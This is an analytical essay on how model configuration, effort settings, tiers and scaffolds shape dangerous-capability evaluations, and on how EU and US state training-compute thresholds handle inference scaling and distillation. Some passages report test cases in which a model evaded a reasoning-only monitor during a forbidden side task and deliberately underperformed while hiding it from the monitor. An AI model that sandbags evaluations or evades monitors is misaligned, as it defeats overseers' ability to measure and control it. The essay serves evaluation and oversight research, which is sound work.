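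Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three ways a paper can mislead readers about current AI. The model may be old, so that better ones existed when the researchers tested it. It may be a lower tier, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available. Or the paper may not describe the configuration. A reader who knows the model's exact name and the test date can look up newer models and higher tiers, but can't look up an effort setting that the researchers never reported.

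The model tested in the median paper was 10.45 ECI points behind the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. This gap reflects only the age and tier of the models, because Epoch AI rates each model by its best scores. If a paper's model was run with weak settings, it was further behind than the ECI gap suggests.

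The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers give no test date. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83. For the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a rated model, the median gap was 3.52 points.

Their estimate for lower tiers is more fragile. They counted a stronger model as an available sibling if the two models were released no more than 90 days apart, which gave a median gap of 12.63 points. But for 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose listed release dates were exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, which puts that pair outside the cutoff and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

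A check of two related subject areas suggested that the search had also missed about 40% of the relevant papers. A language model extracted the data and two people checked a sample, but Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that such a model may share blind spots with the models under study. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to use models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but found no clear evidence of this.

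The paper didn't rerun any of the studies. It notes that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth," and a stronger model might have failed the same test. The disclosure figures show how often readers lack the information to judge a result, not how often the result is wrong.

### Two opposite errors

An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts that Gringras and Salahshoor audited draw conclusions about AI in general. When such an abstract reports a failure, readers may conclude that AI cannot do the task, although the test may show only that one weak configuration failed at it.

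Sometimes a model loses marks for reasons unrelated to the task. In Epoch AI's runs of GPQA Diamond, an older model called Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it lost marks for not writing its answers in the required form. This kind of fault is easy to spot when a score falls below chance, but it could also lower a stronger model's score from 80% to 60% without anyone noticing.

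The opposite error is to conclude from an expensive configuration's high score that the product will do as well in ordinary use. Microsoft (2026) describes medium effort as "usually the default" in its coding tools, with "max" reserved for the hardest problems. Someone who reads a "max" score and keeps the default effort will get a different configuration. The default can also differ between models. According to UK AISI's documentation for Inspect, a request that doesn't set the effort runs at high on Claude Opus 5 and at medium on Opus 5.5.

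A customer who knows how to select the tested configuration may still find it too expensive to use. Opus 5 at max leads Grok 4.6 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, but Artificial Analysis found that Opus took about twice as many turns and used about four times as many input tokens.

A score from a weak configuration is only a lower bound on what the model can do. One genuine success with the same weights, in any scaffold and at any price, disproves the claim that the model can't do a task. A score from an expensive configuration is usually close to the upper limit of what cheaper settings will achieve, so a buyer checking whether a product can do the task needs repeated runs at the settings and price they will actually use.

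## Choosing the configuration for a dangerous-capability evaluation

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a test in which Astra worked without human help for 29 hours before it had a working attack on a web browser. The target was a build that lacked some of the released browser's defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A tester with a 24-hour limit would have recorded a failure. A developer who concludes from such a failure that the model can't produce the attack may release a dangerous model, which is a more serious mistake than a buyer passing over a useful product.

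### Ruling out an ability and testing a safeguard

A dangerous-capability evaluation usually compares a model's ability with a threshold at which the developer has promised stronger protections. A weak configuration gives only a lower bound on that ability, so a low score is evidence that the model lacks the ability only if the tester ran the strongest configuration that a relevant user could use.

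The relevant user depends on the threat. A member of the public can choose the top effort setting, make many attempts and write a scaffold, but has to get past the safeguards. A vetted customer in a restricted-access programme faces fewer safeguards. Someone who stole the weights could remove all the safeguards and fine-tune the model. OpenAI also assesses harm that the model might do without a malicious user, and for that threat the company's internal set-up matters too.

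The **elicitation gap** is the difference between the best score a relevant user could get and the score the tester got:

gap = max S(weights, c; test) − S(weights, t; test)

Here t is the tester's configuration, and the maximum runs over every configuration c that the relevant user could reach. If the user can fine-tune, the weights can vary a little too. Nobody can measure the gap directly, because finding the best configuration would close it. Later work can only put a lower bound on it, as OpenAI did by rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with different API settings.

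Suppose a developer has 400 laboratory-troubleshooting tasks and a threshold of 60%. At medium effort, the model solves 208 tasks (52%), with a 95% interval of about 47% to 57%. At max effort, with the token limit raised to match, it solves 264 (66%), with an interval of about 61% to 71%. Neither interval includes the threshold, so chance is unlikely to explain why the model falls below it at medium effort and above it at max effort.

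If any customer can select max effort, the model has crossed the threshold, and the medium run had an elicitation gap of about 14 points or more. If the company sells only medium effort and keeps the weights secure, customers may be unable to reach the 66% score for now, but the company could change that by offering max effort, with no further training. In either case, "52% at medium effort, one attempt" would be an accurate summary of the medium run, and "below the threshold" would be misleading.

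Evaluators have to find the best reasoning-effort setting by testing. Two days after publishing its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the Vending-Bench entry to say that the model had done best at high effort rather than max.

A safeguard test measures what the product lets through, so it needs the product as deployed, with its classifiers, router and fallback model in place. Each tier with its own safeguards needs its own test.

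Testing the same weights with and without the product's safeguards can reveal things that neither test would alone. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested several variants of one saved model with different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the separate classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading biological screening. Every variant with full production safeguards refused them. Testing only the product would not have shown how little the model's own training contributed to those refusals. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request on the task even without the classifiers.

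A safeguard can fail more often at lower reasoning effort than at the maximum. OpenAI gave Astra a forbidden side task and checked whether a monitor reading only its reasoning would notice. Astra escaped notice more often at lower effort, apparently because longer reasoning gave it more chances to mention the task. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught it in every run. Testers of a reasoning-only monitor should therefore cover the whole range of effort settings, including those a capability test could skip.

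### What OpenAI tested before releasing Astra

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. Critical is the top of its scale, and High is one level down. The company says it tried various prompts and scaffolds, and it describes the results as a lower bound that longer runs or further fine-tuning might exceed. According to OpenAI, the highest cyber scores came from runs without production safeguards. The budget differed a good deal between tests:

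| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws | Progress pooled over five attempts | 100%, even at the lowest effort tested |
| SRE-Bench, 262 reverse-engineering tasks | One attempt; any of four | 88.0%; 99.2% |
| ExploitGym, 869 known flaws | Token ceiling, no time limit | 42.4% |
| CyScenarioBench, 10 long tasks run by the security firm Irregular | Average attempt; at least one success | 59%; 9 of 10 |
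| Expert-supervised work on a browser and an operating system | Codex at Ultra effort, web access, up to 64 subagents | Working attacks on both |

The last row comes closest to the strongest configuration, but a skilled attacker might still do better. OpenAI's experts supervised the runs for safety and could not give the model ideas. This setup suits a threshold defined by what the model can do without human intervention, but it provides weaker evidence of what an expert and the model could do together.

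The card mentions "several" evaluations of this kind and describes two successes, but doesn't give the number of runs or failures. OpenAI also withheld the product names and detailed configurations because some systems might still be unpatched. Neither omission undermines the finding that the ability exists. If OpenAI had used the same tests to conclude that Astra lacked the ability, readers would have needed to know the number and length of the runs.

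The strength of the configuration matters most for the self-improvement verdict, because that verdict is negative. One test gave the model five hours to improve a small language model, while the full version of the benchmark allows ten. In another, OpenAI used a scaffold that spends extra compute to produce a set of strong machine-learning solutions for reference, but scored the models' solutions without that scaffold. Both choices probably lowered the scores, but nothing in the card suggests that either changed the verdict. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). That was a newer model, so its rating doesn't show that the September tests missed something.

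### Counting refusals in a biology test

Astra declines some biology questions, so OpenAI gives two scores for each test of the High threshold, one counting refusals as failures and the other as successes. The fourth column below, calculated from those two scores, excludes the refused questions.

| Test | Threshold | Refusals as failures | Refused questions left out | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
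| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, whether Astra crosses the threshold depends on the scoring rule. On ProtocolQA, Astra stays below the threshold even if every refused question counts as correct, so refusals can't explain why it falls short.

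Counting refusals as successes is the right choice for ruling out an ability, because any error it introduces makes the model look more capable. Vals AI counts refusals as failures, which suits a customer. SecureBio leaves out refused questions, and Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test in SecureBio's own runs. This assumes that the model would have done equally well on the refused questions, but those may be harder than the rest.

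Another solution is to test a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI did this for most of its tests of the Critical biology threshold. The helpful-only version was better at predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells (0.45 against 0.42, with a threshold of 0.75), but worse at predicting protein function (0.35 against 0.40, with a threshold of 0.60). Training against refusals may damage other abilities slightly, or the differences may be due to chance. OpenAI used whichever result was closer to the threshold, which is sensible when neither version is always stronger. Astra fell below the threshold on all four current tests.

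### How Anthropic and Google choose

Anthropic sells one set of weights under two names, Mythos and Fable, so it has to choose which product to test. For version 5.1, it compares the cyber abilities of Mythos, the less restricted product, with those of Opus 5, and reports that Mythos did much better on almost every test. Mythos is the right choice for a capability test because Fable's score would have depended partly on its safeguards.

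Version 5.2 shows how a scaffold can limit the results of a test with human participants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on two scientific scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the company's second biology threshold.

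The teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular product surfaces and tools and not necessarily to the model. Someone with better tools might therefore have done better with the same weights, and the exercise doesn't show how much better. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agrees with the verdict but complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have crossed the threshold. Without knowing that, readers can't tell whether the tool problems could have affected the verdict.

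Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines a Critical Capability Level as one at which a model or system may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* applies the same definition. Under this definition, testers have to judge the ability as if safeguards were missing, but the definition doesn't specify the reasoning effort, number of attempts or scaffold, so two testers could follow it and still get different scores from the same weights.

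### Tiers that rely on another model's evidence

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 but published a system card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post published soon afterwards, argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. As far as its authors knew, OpenAI had released Pro without any safety evaluations. They say it had done the same with GPT-5.2 Pro, and they trace the practice back to at least o3-pro in 2025. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* reports that Pro was available to developers through the API and to subscribers on the Pro and Enterprise plans.

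The 2025 GPT-5 system card describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking with a setting for parallel test-time compute, which lets the system work on several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations with the setting on because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies".

Other companies have faced the same choice. Grok 4.20 can run as one agent or several, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says the evaluations used the single-agent mode unless stated otherwise. Google published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for its higher-compute tier, though a separate card does not necessarily mean that Google ran a full set of new tests.

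There is a good case for applying earlier test results to a new tier that uses the same weights. A parallel tier adds no knowledge to the model, and a determined user could already run the cheaper tier many times. If the original tests allowed as many attempts at the same reasoning effort, they cover the new tier too. New tests also take experts' time and may change nothing if the developer already applies its strongest protections.

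However, a danger threshold is about what a system can do, and more inference can turn occasional successes into frequent ones. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of attempts on average but solved six of the ten challenges at least once. A product tier that made several attempts at each challenge and reliably picked out a successful one would score much closer to 60% than to 27%.

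A tier that selects among several answers adds most for users who can't recognise a correct answer themselves. If a Pro tier selects the right solution to a laboratory problem, it gives a novice something that buying the cheaper tier eight times would not. Groups of agents that divide up a long task also do more than repeat it.

Whether the old evidence is good enough therefore depends on how the developer obtained it. If a model stayed far below a threshold with many attempts at top effort, a parallel tier probably needs no new test, but it does need one if the model fell just short in single attempts. OpenAI could have checked its "strong proxies" assumption by running gpt-5-thinking-pro on just the few tests where gpt-5-thinking came closest to a threshold.

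OpenAI's dots, always-on agents launched on 29 September 2026, run GPT-6 Astra in a different scaffold, with a time-budget setting that guides how long they work. OpenAI reran selected alignment tests with simulated budgets from four minutes to a year, and checked that its safeguards blocked similar shares of requests in the new scaffold. But it carried over Astra's capability ratings for biology and cybersecurity without new tests.

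This makes little difference to the cybersecurity rating, because Astra was already at the top level. The High rating for biology is less certain, because an agent that works for much longer might get closer to Critical. The capability section of the dots appendix has no entry for self-improvement, the one category in which Astra was below High and where persistence could plausibly help.

### How much a larger budget adds

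OpenAI's cards report the effects of extra attempts, tokens and hours separately. On SRE-Bench, allowing four attempts instead of one raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 55.9% to 68.7% and Astra's from 88.0% to 99.2%. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, Sol would have scored 1 − 0.441⁴, or 96.2%, with four attempts. Its actual score was 27.5 points lower because it kept failing many of the same tasks.

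Allowing more tokens can reverse the ranking of two models. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Sol outscored GPT-5.6 Sol at similar numbers of output tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol could use many more tokens and eventually reached 30.3%, while GPT-6 Sol stopped at 22.1%. A test with a tight token limit would have made the older model look less capable than the newer one. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests finding flaws in browser code, the two models were roughly level at similar token counts, but their best scores were 79.1% and 66.3%.

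External testers often have much less time than the 41 hours Astra spent on the browser. The UK AI Security Institute reported that limited testing time restricted its analysis of how easily Astra's reasoning can be monitored, and it could not complete the tests involving agents. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report two weeks after that. If an external tester finds no dangerous ability, readers should check how long the longest run was before relying on that result.

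### When to test again

Many changes can make an old verdict unsafe without any change to the weights. The right test depends on what has changed:

| Change | Example | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New effort level or multi-agent mode | Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode | Capability tests that fell short of a threshold |
| Longer limits or faster output | Fable 5.2's fast mode | Capability tests in which runs reached a limit |
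| Better scaffold or tools | OpenAI's dots | Capability tests near a threshold, and safeguard tests |
| Relaxed safeguards | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Safeguard tests; capability tests too if the originals had safeguards on |
| New weights | The October update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Both kinds, unless evidence from a stronger model covers them |

Evaluators can easily overlook speed when choosing a configuration. Anthropic offers a mode in which Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 generate text up to 2.5 times as fast. In an exercise with a 16-hour limit, a model in that mode could write up to 2.5 times as much, although the human participants might not keep up with it.

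Relaxing safeguards can greatly change what customers receive. Daybreak Blue, a level of access to OpenAI's models for vetted security defenders, raised the share of proof-of-concept exploit tasks that Astra completed from 2.4% to 92%. The ability was already in the weights, so a capability test without safeguards would remain valid. But more people can now use that ability, so the developer has to reconsider whether its other protections are sufficient. In a smaller example, Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 could.

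A developer can release new weights only weeks after the last set. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September 2026, and on 7 October it had a separate safety document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), ready for updated versions. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol High for cybersecurity in September, but GPT-6.2 Sol was at Critical by 17 November, as EconoTimes reports.

Developers sometimes skip a test because a stronger model has already passed it. OpenAI did not run its Critical biology tests on GPT-6 Luna, which had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test of the High threshold. Anthropic supported its assessment of Opus 5 partly by noting that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5. Relying on such comparisons saves a lot of work and is reasonable when the gap is large. But a model that is weaker overall may be stronger in one dangerous subject, and the ExploitGym results show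 that a ranking of models at one token budget may not hold at another.

The companies' statements about their frameworks leave room for judgement about when to retest. Google's definition covers "models or systems", which could include a new scaffold around old weights. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies safety measures before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra card that longer runs or other scaffolds could reveal more ability. None of these statements automatically requires retesting when a company introduces a new effort level or a longer time limit. The dots launch did prompt new tests of alignment and safeguards, whereas GPT-5.4 Pro apparently prompted none. A rule that listed which settings require retesting would be more predictable and would not depend on whether a company presents a change as a new product.

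### Safety margins and score-against-compute curves

A developer can't repeat every test after every change, so one option is to leave a safety margin by acting on a score somewhat below the threshold. Google uses an alert threshold for this purpose. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level.

The margin has to be at least as large as the changes it is meant to cover. In the hypothetical above, moving from medium to max effort added 14 points, so a five-point margin would have been too small. The margin also has to allow for chance. GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2% on the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, less than one question below the 80% threshold. OpenAI treats the model as High in biology anyway.

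A developer can also measure the score at several budgets and extend the curve. **Suppose, again hypothetically,** that a different model attempts the 400 laboratory tasks and scores 30% with 25,000 tokens per task, 37% with 100,000 and 44% with 400,000. Each fourfold increase adds seven points, so for a budget of B tokens:

predicted score = 44 + 7 × log₄(B / 400,000)

If the best-funded relevant user could use 2 million tokens per task, the model's predicted score is 52%, eight points below the 60% threshold. The model would reach the threshold at about 9.5 million tokens per task, or about 4.8 times as many.

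This margin is less safe than it looks. With 400 tasks, each measured score has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the errors are independent, extending the line to 2 million tokens increases the standard error to about four points, so the threshold is only two standard errors above the prediction. After an 80% price cut, like the one OpenAI made for GPT-5.6 Luna, the same user could buy five times as many tokens with the same budget, which would use up the entire compute margin.

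The calculation also assumes that the line stays straight, which it can't for a single all-or-nothing task. If Astra's work on the browser had been scored only on success, it would have scored zero at 10 hours and at 20, and a curve through those points would have predicted zero at 30. Partial credit gives earlier warning, as in ExploitBench, which checks for 16 separate steps towards a full attack. But Astra got full marks on ExploitBench at the lowest effort tested, and a curve that starts at 100% can't predict performance on harder targets.

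A flat curve can be just as misleading if the scaffold causes it. For example, giving Astra more compute in ARC Prize's Standard scaffold would not necessarily have shown how well it could do in the Provider Adapter.

The method also depends on the model performing as well as it can. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would underperform without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. Such a model could produce a smooth, reassuring curve.

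A developer can reasonably extend a curve to a new budget when the only change is more of the same kind of computing and the new budget is close to the measured range. A new scaffold or a multi-agent mode needs fresh runs at two or three budgets, mainly on tasks that the old configuration narrowly failed. If the new scores are clearly above the old curve, the developer needs to repeat the full test.

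## Applying training-compute thresholds and legal definitions of a model

Developers mostly decide for themselves when a change calls for a new test, but laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois determine which developers must assess severe risks. Each of the four laws sets a training-compute threshold. A higher effort setting or a better scaffold can change what a model can do without bringing it closer to that threshold.

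### What the thresholds count

Training compute depends mainly on the number of weights and the amount of training text. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, the usual estimate is six operations per weight per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, operations. That is just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the three state laws.

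| Law | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits due from 2028 |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that if a model meets the EU AI Act's training-compute threshold, the Act presumes it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training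 starts.

A provider can contest the classification with evidence that the model is not among the most advanced, such as benchmark results. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, so Anthropic couldn't use Claude Fable's classifiers to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

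According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council approved changes to some EU AI rules in June, so anyone who needs the exact wording should check the consolidated Act.

The three state laws define a frontier model in almost the same words. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above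 $500 million.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with one similar to California's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois followed in July and was the first state to require outside audits.

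### Five changes and what the law makes of them

A developer can change its product in many ways after the first training run. The table applies the four laws to five of them.

| Change by the developer | Counted compute | EU | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher effort setting | None, unless it takes extra training | Same model, with a continuing duty to assess risk | No rule; the developer judges whether the change is substantial |
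| New tier on the same weights | None | Same model | As above |
| New scaffold | None | Same model, inside a new system | As above |
| Further reinforcement learning | Yes | Same model, with a higher total | Counts towards 10²⁶, and may be a substantial modification |
| Smaller distilled model | Its own training; the larger model's share is unclear | Possibly the same model as the larger one | No mention of distillation |

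The laws differ most in how they decide when a changed model is a new one. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, the stage that builds its general abilities, and treats everything the provider does to it afterwards as development of the same model. A new effort level or scaffold therefore needs no new classification, but providers of systemic-risk models must still assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, including any that such a change creates.

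State laws require a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. None of the three laws defines "substantially". Each large developer has to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. One company could treat a multi-agent mode as a substantial modification while another treats it as a setting, and both would be following their frameworks.

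OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without a system card of its own. If Pro ran the same weights as GPT-5.4 Thinking, it added no training compute and was hardly a new frontier model. It could still be a substantially modified version if "modified" refers to what the customer receives rather than to the weights. Both readings are possible, so releasing Pro without its own card doesn't by itself show that OpenAI broke California's law.

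The definitions don't settle the question for scaffolds either. California and New York define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which could describe a model and its scaffold together. But a frontier model must also meet the compute threshold, and adding a scaffold to a trained model doesn't increase its training compute. Harm from a frontier model combined with other software, such as a scaffold, still counts as a catastrophic risk if the model contributed materially.

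Selecting an effort setting usually adds no training compute, but a developer may have to train the model to respond to a new effort level, as DeepSeek did. That training counts toward a training-compute threshold, as does the reinforcement learning that makes a model reason better at every level.

Suppose the 100-billion-weight model writes 100 million practice solutions of 30,000 tokens each. At two operations per weight for each token, writing them takes 6 × 10²³ operations. Training on them, at six operations per weight for each token, takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴. The model's total rises from 9 × 10²⁴ to about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which crosses the EU threshold. Writing the same solutions for customers would also take 6 × 10²³ operations, but those operations would not count toward the threshold.

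### Distilled models

Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". It is the hardest of the five changes to classify because the student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute used to train the teacher.

If a teacher model used 3 × 10²⁶ operations and its student's own training used 5 × 10²⁴, the compute counted for the student under the state laws probably depends on its starting weights. If the developer started from random weights, then on the natural reading only the student's own training counts, which is one-twentieth of the threshold. If the developer pruned the teacher's weights and trained them further, the student looks like a modification of "a preceding foundation model", and the count would include the teacher's original run, for a total of 3.05 × 10²⁶.

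The two students could score the same on every test. A developer that wanted to avoid a transparency report would have a reason to choose the first method, but the teacher would still make it a frontier developer.

The EU rules apply more broadly when one company makes both the teacher and the student model. The Commission defines "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends. A provider's own distilled version could therefore count as part of the teacher's lifecycle and inherit its classification. But a student with its own large pre-training run could equally be seen as starting a new lifecycle, and the main text of the guidelines doesn't specify which interpretation applies.

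Recital 111 of the Act also includes synthetic data generation in the compute count. If the teacher used 2 × 10²⁴ operations to generate the student's training text, the student's total would be 7 × 10²⁴, still below the 10²⁵ threshold. The student would exceed the threshold only if the teacher's own training also counted.

### When another company modifies the model

Under a separate EU rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and its new provider must notify the Commission.

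A modifier often can't find out how much compute the original model took. If it can't estimate the figure either, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Oddly, this can make the outcome depend on what the modifier knows. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10²⁴ operations modifying a model that took 3 × 10²⁶. If it knows the original figure, its limit is a third of that, or 10²⁶, and the modification is well below it. If it doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the same modification exceeds the limit and makes the company responsible for a systemic-risk model.

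The rule can also miss small changes with large effects. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests might take far less than a third of its training compute, yet greatly increase the risk. The Commission's general test could cover this case, because the one-third figure is only indicative. But its FAQ presents the figure as the condition for becoming a provider, so a company that read only the FAQ would conclude that it had no duties.

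The state laws have no such fraction. They count the original training run in a modified model's total, so a lightly fine-tuned open-weight frontier model is probably still a frontier model. Whether the company that fine-tuned it is a frontier developer is less certain. In California and New York, the definition depends on how much computing power "the person has used", which suggests that the original developer's computing doesn't count toward that company's total.

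### Compute per answer

The compute that a customer uses depends on the length and number of the answers. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, so:

compute per answer ≈ 2 × weights × tokens per attempt × attempts

This leaves out the cost of reading the prompt and the extra work of attending to a long text. It also assumes that a single attempt produces all its tokens one after another with the full set of weights. For the 100-billion-weight model, the figures are:

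| Use | Tokens written | Operations per answer | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Long reasoning | 30,000 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Long reasoning, 64 attempts | 1.9 million | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Long reasoning, 1,024 attempts | 31 million | 6.1 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁴ |

Compute per answer grows by a factor of about 31,000 from the first row to the last, while the training compute counted toward the legal threshold stays the same. Even the answer that uses the most compute takes less than a millionth of the training compute, which is why a single customer can afford it. But at 100 million long answers a day, the model would use as much compute in 15 days as in its whole training, and none of the compute used for answers would count toward the threshold.

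### Does inference scaling defeat the thresholds?

Ord makes the best-known version of this objection in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). The laws use training compute as a stand-in for ability, which worked reasonably well while better models came mainly from larger training runs. If developers can instead make models more capable by using more compute on each answer, a model below the threshold may do what regulators expected only from models above it. A threshold also gives developers a reason to put additional spending into inference, which won't count toward it.

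Suppose that using ten times as much inference compute improves performance as much as tripling training compute. Going from a short answer to 64 long attempts multiplies inference compute by 1,920, which would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 37. The example model would then perform like one trained with 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above all four thresholds. If ten times as much inference compute is equivalent to only 1.5 times the training compute, the model would perform like one trained with 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below the states'.

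No single rate for converting inference compute to training compute works for every task, because the benefit of inference varies so much between tasks. For example, more reasoning effort greatly raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score on very hard mathematics but barely changed it on graduate science questions. So there is good evidence for the objection's main premise, that inference can add ability that isn't reflected in training compute, but not for the claim that inference can replace training in general.

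One reply is that a threshold is only a first filter. It identifies the developers who must look for dangerous abilities and doesn't have to measure those abilities itself. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" and chose it because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The guidelines cover the model's whole life, so a provider whose model is above the threshold has to keep assessing it as effort levels and scaffolds change.

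This is a good answer for models already above the threshold, at least in the EU. In the US states, it depends on what the developer considers substantial. It doesn't help with a model below the threshold that becomes dangerous through heavy inference or distillation. The Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include a model's autonomy and the tools it can access, so a scaffold could affect the decision, but someone has to notice the model first. The state laws have no equivalent power, though California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

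Defenders of the thresholds can also point out that larger training runs still matter. Extra inference improves results only up to a limit that depends on the weights. In the Rails tests, GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum effort solved less than GPT-6 Astra did at its default, and on ExploitGym GPT-6 Sol levelled off below GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show that inference achieves more with some weights than with others. They are weaker evidence for the importance of training compute, because a developer can also improve weights with better data or methods.

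If models trained with more compute gain more from each inference token, then additional inference makes a training-compute threshold more useful for finding the most capable systems but less useful for ruling out risk from models below it. A developer or regulator shouldn't treat training compute below 10²⁵ FLOP as evidence that a model is safe at every effort setting.

If the thresholds were lowered to allow for inference, almost every provider of a general-purpose model would take on duties that the Act meant for the most advanced ones. Dividing 10²⁵ by 37, the first exchange rate above, gives about 2.7 × 10²³, which is close to the 10²³ at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose.

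### Adding revenue and capability tests

The states already combine compute with revenue. Revenue is easy to check and spares small firms duties they can't afford, but it doesn't measure a model's ability. Adding a revenue threshold therefore doesn't resolve Ord's objection, because a company with $100 million in revenue that runs a distilled model with thousands of attempts per task would fall below both thresholds.

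Capability tests do answer it, because they measure what compute is a proxy for. The EU Act allows for such tests. Its legal category is high-impact capabilities, and training compute is one basis for presuming that a model has them. The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act.

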